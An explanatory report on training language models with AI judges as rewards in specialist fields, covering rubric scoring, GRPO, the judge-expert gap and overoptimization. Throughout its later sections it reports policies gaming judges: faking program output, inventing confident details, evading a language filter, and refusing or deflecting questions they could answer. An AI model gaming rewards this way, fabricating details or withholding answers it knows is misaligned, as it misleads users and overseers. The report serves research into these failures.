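# Training AI on rewards from judges that doctors, lawyers and mathematicians would overrule

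## How an AI judge becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Ordinary software can do the scoring when a task has a checkable result, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. Medical consultations, legal memoranda and written proofs can't be checked this way, so developers of models for these fields increasingly use a second language model to score the answers. This second model is called an AI judge, or the training judge when its scores serve as the reward. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The judge's score is the only information about quality that the training algorithm receives, so if the judge gives high scores to work that a qualified specialist would reject, the policy can learn to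 produce more of it.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case in which a judge gave an answer credit for a requirement it didn't meet. A patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. The judge grades answers against a checklist, one item of which requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer mentions that guidelines differ across regions but contains no questions. The judge still marks the location item as satisfied. Even someone without medical training could see that the answer is flawed, because it doesn't give the patient the check-up schedule they asked for.

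A judge can also reward a bad answer without misreading anything. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer containing a safe instruction with a version containing a hundredfold dose error. The same judge graded both against the same checklist and gave them indistinguishable scores. Across three medical benchmarks, the paper traces most such misses to checklists with no item mentioning the fact that the error changed.

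### The training loop

Most later studies build on a method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI developed in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In this literature, a rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one question. For their medical training set, they had GPT-4o write each question's rubric from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

Training then repeats one cycle. The algorithm draws a question, and the policy (a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B) writes 16 answers to it. A judge, here GPT-4o-mini, reads each answer alongside the rubric and decides which criteria the answer meets. A formula turns those verdicts into one score per answer. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour the higher-scoring answers, and the next cycle samples from the adjusted policy.

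The judge follows an ordinary prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints one in full. The judge must return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. It must answer "true" only if the response meets every part of the criterion, except that the response need not include every item in a list introduced by words like "such as".

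The formula is a weighted share:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, even if the judge is wrong. The reward $r$ therefore runs from 0 to 1.

For example, one published rubric grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction carries its own risks. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one "pitfall" that penalises answers for not mentioning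 overcorrection. When Gunjal and colleagues add up criteria explicitly, they weight these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so a perfect answer scores 5.3 points.

An answer might apply the formula, use the patient's figures and recognise how severe the acidosis is, but recommend giving all 780 mEq at once. That answer earns 2.0 points, a reward of 0.38. If the judge also wrongly credits the dosing criterion, the answer earns 3.0 points, a reward of 0.57.

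The weights are a matter of judgement. *MedUPS* (2026), which describes a model for diagnosing uncommon cases, had DeepSeek-Chat grade four qualities from 0 to 2 and gave correctness three times the weight of completeness. It fixed those weights in advance and did not test how much the result depends on them. Instead of adding up weighted scores, some teams show the judge the rubric and ask for one overall rating, which did best in Gunjal and colleagues' own comparison.

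### From rewards to an update

A reward of 0.57 means nothing until the algorithm compares it with something. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the comparison is with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Most implementations also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point.

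Each answer is scored relative to the others in its group, so one wrong verdict changes the scores of the whole group. Suppose the policy wrote just four answers to the bicarbonate question. We can use points instead of rewards in this example because the division removes the scale.

| Answer | Points | Advantage | Advantage if the judge wrongly credits the first answer's dose |
|---|---|---|---|
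| Recommends the full 780 mEq | 2.0 (3.0 with the wrong credit) | −1.14 | +0.37 |
| Warns against full correction, names no dose | 2.3 | −0.57 | −1.36 |
| Recommends 150 mEq, explains little | 2.7 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Recommends 150 mEq, shows the calculation | 3.4 | +1.53 | +1.36 |

Training then reinforces the dangerous answer and suppresses a safe one, even though the judge graded the safe answer correctly. Fan and Yoon found the same kind of reversal in groups of answers recorded during real training, where removing a single mistaken award could flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

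Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences on questions where the answers score nearly alike, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers earn identical rewards and the sixteenth is wrongly credited with meeting one more criterion. The criterion's weight cancels out, so the sixteenth answer's advantage is √15, about 3.9, whether the criterion was essential or optional, and a trivial grading error can affect training as much as a serious one.

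### Why specialist fields use AI judges

Training uses AI judges because it needs more verdicts than experts could practically give. The medical training set in *Rubrics as Rewards* has about 20,000 questions. With 16 answers per question and 7.5 criteria per answer, one pass through the set requires about 2.4 million verdicts, all while training runs. Farrow and colleagues call clinical review the gold standard for medical answers but say it is hard to scale.

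An older alternative is to collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a separate reward model to predict them. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to reward surface features like length and formatting. Anyone can at least read a rubric to see what it rewards.

Their results explain why the method spread. On medical conversations, the best rubric-based training beat training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the corresponding gain was up to 7%. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the finished models, so part of the medical gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science test is less exposed to this problem because its correct options are fixed, and the gain there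 was much smaller.

### HealthBench

The medical conversations in that comparison came from HealthBench, a benchmark that Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. Much of the medical research in this report relies on it. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians, for a total of more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the sum of their points divided by the total positive points available. Researchers use HealthBench for both training and testing, so it matters whether a result is based on held-out criteria, meaning expert-written criteria that were never used as reward.

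A smaller part, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 criteria that recur across many conversations and that OpenAI describes as validated by at least two physicians. These criteria also come with a large body of physicians' own verdicts. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 186 physicians gave 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements on 29,511 cases, usually two physicians to a case. This makes it possible to ask how well an AI judge matches doctors, and how well doctors match one another. (It also puts the 2.4 million verdicts in proportion. They are about forty times as many.)

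### The judge–expert gap

The judge–expert gap is the set of cases where the AI judge's verdict differs from the one qualified experts would give. The judge can reward something an expert would reject (false credit) or refuse credit for something an expert would accept (false rejection). Both distort training, but false credit is more worrying because the policy can learn to produce the outputs that earn it.

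Studies often measure the gap with macro-F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the experts agree when the judge gives that verdict) and recall (how often the judge gives that verdict when the experts do). The averaging matters because 77% of the physicians' judgements on HealthBench are "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but score only about 0.44.

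GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, scores 0.709. This modest score partly reflects disagreement among the physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases. When two physicians disagree, any verdict the judge gives will contradict one of them. Arora and colleagues found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, and it is hard to see what more one could ask of a judge on the cases where physicians split.

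Removing a few harsh or lenient graders wouldn't help much either. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was grading. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains 81.8% of it, which seems to arise case by case. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, for criteria about seeking missing context, like the one in the stent example. False credit is therefore clearly defined only where specialists would agree.

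Meeting a checklist is different from satisfying a specialist. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), hospital physicians in China wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians graded them against checklists of 30 items. The answers met about 34% of the items, though they were presumably competent. Doctors write what the case seems to need, and a long checklist also includes much that they leave unsaid.

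### Why agreement on fixed answers is not enough

The natural way to vet a judge is to have experts grade some answers and see whether the judge agrees. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for GPT-4o-mini. It scored a macro-F1 of 76.3 out of 100 against medical experts' labels, while three of the strongest models then available scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Given those figures, a developer might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini because it is cheaper.

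Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a policy using GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as the reward. They checked those verdicts against three reference judges, which are stronger or independent AI judges that play no part in the reward: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers from the policy's starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of criteria. Measured against that majority, 10.3% of its verdicts were false credit and 6.8% were false rejections. Every 25 steps during training, they looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. The weighted share of these that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

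The 10.3% and the 39% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all verdicts and the second is a share of new credits only. The rise within the run is more informative, because the judge was the same model with the same prompt throughout and only the answers changed.

A fixed test set samples the answers a model writes at one point in time, while training searches for answers that score well, either because they are good or because the judge overrates them. If the judge overrates a phrase that appears in one answer in a hundred, the error will barely affect the results of an agreement test. In training, each appearance gets a positive advantage and makes the next more likely, until the phrase is in nearly every answer. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, the quality the reward was meant to measure. How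 fast it happens depends on the kind of error, and random errors do less harm than systematic ones.

### The curve that rises and falls

The standard measurement of this effect predates rubric-based training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model optimises an imperfect proxy for it. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies.

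The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For reinforcement learning the curve was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, where one generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best,

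$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the original model. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond those points the optimised model is worse than the original, and the decline can't be detected from the proxy's score alone.

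Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. A penalty on divergence did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and acted much like stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the role of data. In its analysis, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

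These formulas describe small reward models trained on comparisons, so we shouldn't expect the same coefficients for a large language model reading a rubric. The general shape is more likely to apply. Mahmoud and colleagues' run against GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern, in which the reward from the training judge rose sharply while the reference judges' scores improved far less and then flattened.

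### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what this kind of training does to a model rest on evidence of quite different strength.

The best evidence comes from doctors, lawyers or mathematicians judging what the model writes after training, preferably beside what it wrote before and without knowing which is which. This addresses the gap between judge and experts directly. It is slow and expensive, so samples are small, and the experts' own disagreements limit its precision. Studies that involve experts only at another stage do not provide this evidence. Farrow and colleagues, for example, had twelve clinical reviewers examine errors that the researchers had planted in answers. This showed that the errors matter clinically, but it did not show what training does.

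Stronger AI judges applying expert-written criteria come next, as when GPT-4.1 grades a trained model on HealthBench. These tests are cheap enough to repeat throughout a run and can reveal that a policy has learned the quirks of its training judge, but they can't detect a mistake that both judges make. Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments use machine-generated rubrics, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than the additional tests on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

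Simulations with a known correct reward, such as those of Gao and colleagues, give the cleanest curves because the researchers can compute true quality at every step. They can do this only because they defined true quality beforehand. A simulation can show that a mechanism works and how it responds when one condition changes, but people who know the field must judge whether a real medical or legal model has gone wrong in that way.

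## Which judge errors training amplifies

Whether the policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors matters more than how often the judge makes them. A judge that rewards one bad answer in five at random will slow training, but one that rewards only one in fifty can ruin the model if the same phrase always causes the error.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of judge error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually good or bad. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a keyword, a format or a subject. Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to produce features that earn false credit or avoid features that cause false rejection.

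### The cost of random errors

Let $a$ be the false-credit rate, the probability that the judge credits a bad answer, and $b$ the false-rejection rate, the probability that it refuses credit for a good one. If credit is worth 1 and no credit 0, good answers earn $1-b$ on average and bad answers earn $a$. The difference is

$$J=(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that credits good and bad answers at the same rate, such as one that decides by coin flip or credits every answer.

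With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, good answers score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If every criterion on a checklist has these error rates, differences between checklist scores shrink by the same factor on average, because each score is a weighted average of such verdicts. An answer that should score 0.4 then gets 0.48 on average, and one that should score 0.8 gets 0.76.

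Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does under GRPO. On average, the advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If half the answers are good, a perfect judge produces a gap of 2, and the judge in our example produces a gap of about 1.41. The share of bad answers, $p$, then changes according to

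$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every term in the product except $J$ is positive as long as the policy writes both good and bad answers, so the sign of $J$ determines whether bad answers become rarer or more common. If $J$ is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, and if it is negative, meaning the judge credits bad answers more often than good ones, bad answers eventually replace the good ones. The size of $J$ affects only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge, and by the same rule $J=0.7$ takes about 1.4 times as many. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while flipping its rewards at random, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

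### One wrong credit in a group of eight

Averages hide what happens in a single update. Suppose the policy writes two good answers and six bad ones. At a false-credit rate of 0.2, the judge will typically credit about one of the six. Say it credits that one and both good answers, and rejects the other five. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx+1.29\quad\text{(credited)},\qquad \frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx-0.77\quad\text{(not credited)}$$

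This update reinforces the bad answer as strongly as the good ones. A correct judge would have given the two good answers +1.73 and all six bad ones −0.58.

If the error was random, it does little lasting harm. The six bad answers still average −0.43, so training makes bad answers less likely overall, and the judge's next mistake will probably involve a different answer. If the error was systematic, the judge will again reward some feature of the credited answer, and the update makes that feature more common.

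Suppose that later in training four of the six bad answers have the feature. The judge is the same, but its false-credit rate has risen from 1/6 to 4/6, and $J$ has dropped from 0.83 to 0.33. Once all six have it, $J$ is 0. Every answer in the group then earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops with only two of the eight answers correct.

A value of $J$ measured before training can therefore mislead. If the starting model's answers in the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues met half the criteria, GPT-4o-mini's errors at the start of the run correspond to an $a$ of about 0.21, a $b$ of about 0.14 and a $J$ of about 0.66. For these values, the formula predicts slower but sound learning. It does not predict the growing share of wrong credits that followed.

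### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic grading errors by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A simple program graded the answers, and the researchers deliberately built errors into it. Because software could compute every correct answer, they could track the models' real accuracy alongside the reward. The errors were simulated, so the study can't show which errors real judges make.

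The table gives each model's average accuracy on 500 new problems, before training and after 500 steps with each reward.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Credits a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
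| Credits answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Credits any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Credits any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. In most runs, accuracy still ended fairly near the result without errors, although OLMo3-7B was 13.5 points short after losing credit for half of its correct answers. Rejecting answers with the formula marker also slowed learning, because the models first had to learn to stop using the marker.

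Crediting near misses caused the models to plateau. By about step 50, the grader was crediting almost every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from, as in the group of eight once every answer earns credit. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but rewarding "python" led to a collapse that left both models far worse than they started.

Error rates at the start of training did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse even where the initial false-credit rate was very low. They also changed the near-miss rule to credit wrong answers on only one side of the correct value. This rule credits strictly fewer wrong answers but did more damage, especially to OLMo3-7B. They argue that crediting errors on both sides still trains the model towards the correct value, while crediting one side trains it to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

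### Why one rewarded word did more damage than another

The policies learned a whole way of answering that went with the rewarded word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program followed by its output, but no program had run, and the number in the output was arbitrary.

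Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect judge. In our group of eight, this advantage is +1.73 for good answers and −0.58 for bad ones. A trigger that appears in one good answer and one bad answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and a trigger that appears only in bad answers has −0.58. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average, so rewarding the trigger does at least some good.

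To test the measure, researchers trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. The phrase's conditional advantage and how common it was at the start mattered most. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and the model's final accuracy was 2%. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in correct work (+0.27), and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model learned to answer correctly without it and reached 89% accuracy.

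A judge's flaw is therefore dangerous only if the policy triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the reward that destroyed the other two models did it no harm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a similar result with AI judges of mathematics. The flaw that a small policy exploited first was usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy already produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

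The trigger's reliability also matters. When the grader credited "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. In the group of eight, a trigger that works half the time brings +1.29 when it works and −0.77 when it fails, and correct answers do better.

Occasionally using a correct grader helped with some errors more than others. When it was used on every tenth step, training runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a correct grader on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

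### False rejections

False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances because they don't give the policy a new way to earn reward. If a judge's only errors are false rejections, every answer it accepts is good, and the policy can raise its reward only by writing more of those answers.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme grader that rejected every answer in English, including, at first, nearly all the correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers. Both models still learned arithmetic, after a longer delay, but they had a way round the rule. If a judge rejects every answer on some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from on that subject.

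The argument fails if the policy can earn reward without answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a credited answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge is more likely than not to give credit. If the judge keeps rejecting correct answers of one kind, the policy gets the most reward by saying "I don't know" instead of giving them.

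Training amplified a strict AI judge's errors about the capitals of former states. The 750 training questions for Llama-3.1-8B included twelve such capitals that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set its threshold above 0.98 so that training would teach the model to abstain when unsure. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known before, even though it had never trained on those questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered about 95% of the refused questions correctly.

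To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. The model refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall abstention rate revealed the loss.

In the same experiments, when a lenient judge credited a particular wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a kind of question did spread, and so did preferences about form. Models trained with a grader that favoured long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A medical or legal model can often say something like "I don't know" by telling people to see a professional. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, so we don't yet know whether a judge's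 doubts could make a model stop answering a whole class of medical questions.

### Noisy rewards in code training

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, seems to contradict all this. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward, and added noise by picking problems at random and inverting every test result for all the programs the model had written for them. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's average test score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with clean rewards. The loss was about two points at 30% and large at 40% and above. The uncertainty is wider than the smaller differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

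The algebra explains why the model tolerated so much noise. Inverting all the rewards in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A$$

This is the formula for $J$ with both error rates equal to $p$. It leaves out a small penalty for answers with no program, which Plesner and colleagues never inverted. At 20% noise, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. The researchers also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no pattern to learn.

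The two studies' results are consistent where they overlap. In the arithmetic task, randomly rewarding 20% of wrong answers lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by only 1.6 points. The studies differ on which errors to expect from a real judge, and Plesner and colleagues' experiments with AI judges provide some evidence on that. They replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the real score fell. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from errors that the policy had learned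 to trigger.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and reconciled their findings in the same way, concluding that the result depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs. They also show that random errors can do harm. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. A fixed training budget, or a penalty on moving far from the starting model, can make the loss permanent. False credits also seem to do more harm than false rejections, even when both are random. At $J=0.3$, Rad and colleagues' coding models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false credits, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model,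 so nearly all of this evidence comes from one family of models.

### Two reward models with different prices

Planted keywords are artificial, and real judges have preferences that are harder to see. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared two reward models of the older kind, which learn from preferences between pairs of answers instead of reading a rubric. The researchers trained one from a Qwen model and the other from a Llama model, using the same pool of comparisons, and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy.

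Neither reward model checks facts. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as answers that didn't. But each model gave extra reward, which Wang and colleagues call "prices", for certain ways of answering. The Qwen reward model rewarded confident specifics. It scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the untrained policies' answers. The Llama reward model rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

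Wang and colleagues then asked the policies about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, along with 300 ordinary factual questions. An AI judge labelled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

| Policy | Reward model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
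|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Much of this tendency existed before training, so the reward model mostly strengthened an existing fault. The Llama reward model changed behavior more. Policies trained on it invented far less, but they left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically giving advice on how to find the answer instead. Invention rates alone would therefore make this training look very successful.

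Agreement with users' mistakes didn't grow. The policies' tendency to adopt a suggested wrong answer stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level, and neither reward model penalised it or gave it extra reward. Faults tend to spread when the judge rewards them, but can persist without getting worse if it just doesn't penalise them.

A reward model's preference for an error before training doesn't always predict whether training will amplify that error. The Llama reward model also favoured invented details in the untrained Llama policy's answers, by 0.56 standard deviations, yet that policy's rate of invention fell from 95% to 30% during training, presumably because deflecting the question earned even higher rewards.

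These policies have only 1 to 2 billion parameters and were trained on general prompts, so the percentages won't carry over to medical or legal models, but the mechanism might. A judge that can't check a dose or a case citation has to score answers on other features, and training will increase the features it favours. If it favours confident detail, the policy may learn to supply doses and citations whether or not they are right, and if it favours caution, the policy may learn to send every patient to a doctor and every client to a lawyer. The judge's overall accuracy is little help in predicting which will happen, since these two reward models were equally accurate.

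## Medical answers credited for things they do not say

The judge in the stent example failed even though it had a checklist, which should make a judge hard to fool. Each criterion names something the answer should contain, and checking for it often takes careful reading rather than medical knowledge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often such failures happen, how they change during training and what kinds of criteria they involve.

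### Four runs with two training judges

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, with machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge and one with a strong one, keeping all other settings the same. To choose the judges, they had seven models grade the untrained policy's answers and compared each model's verdicts with the majority verdict of the three reference judges. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run, as the strong one.

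| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the majority | False credit | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These errors are shares of all verdicts, so they don't measure how often the judge credits a criterion that the answer fails. The reference judges gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available reward on medical test questions. If the policy's answers met about a quarter of the criteria (the last section assumed half), GPT-4o-mini credited 14% of the unmet criteria and rejected 27% of the met ones. Gupta and Joshi cite the shares in the table as evidence that rubric judges "fail mostly by accepting". Most of the errors were wrong acceptances, but on this estimate only because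 there were about three times as many unmet criteria as met ones.

By the same estimate, out of 100 medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini would credit about 18 correctly and 10 wrongly, so more than a third of its credits were wrong before training began. GPT-OSS-120B would credit about 22 correctly and 5 wrongly, so 18% of its credits would be wrong.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues give the name "exploitation rate" to the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject. They computed it every 25 training steps from the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions:

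$$E_t=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,N_j\,U_j}{\sum_j w_j\,N_j}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. $N_j$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. $U_j$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion, and 0 if any of them accepts it. Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three reference judges reject the criteria weighted 4 and 1, and two of the three reject the one weighted 3. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%, because the criterion weighted 3 is left out of the numerator when even one reference judge accepts it.

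The weak judge's rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The strong judge's rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The medical runs started close to the error rates estimated above for all credits, 36% for the weak judge and 18% for the strong one. New credits were therefore about as unreliable as old ones at first, and under the weak judge they became much less reliable. (In science, the same estimate gives 43% for the weak judge, so its new credits were already worse than average by the first measurement.)

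The rate can rise because the policy receives more wrong credits or because it receives fewer right ones. The reference judges' scores suggest that it was receiving fewer right ones. Their average score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The self-internalization gap, a signal computed from the policy's own word probabilities, also peaked at step 250.

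Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models earned higher scores from the reference judges.

The researchers also tested both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' held-out criteria, and neither the training judges nor the three reference judges took part.

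| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain, based on the scores Mahmoud and colleagues list, though they report the loss as 25%. It still finished well above the untrained model, so training with the weak judge helped overall by this measure. The loss came from training for too long, and the training reward did not show when to stop.

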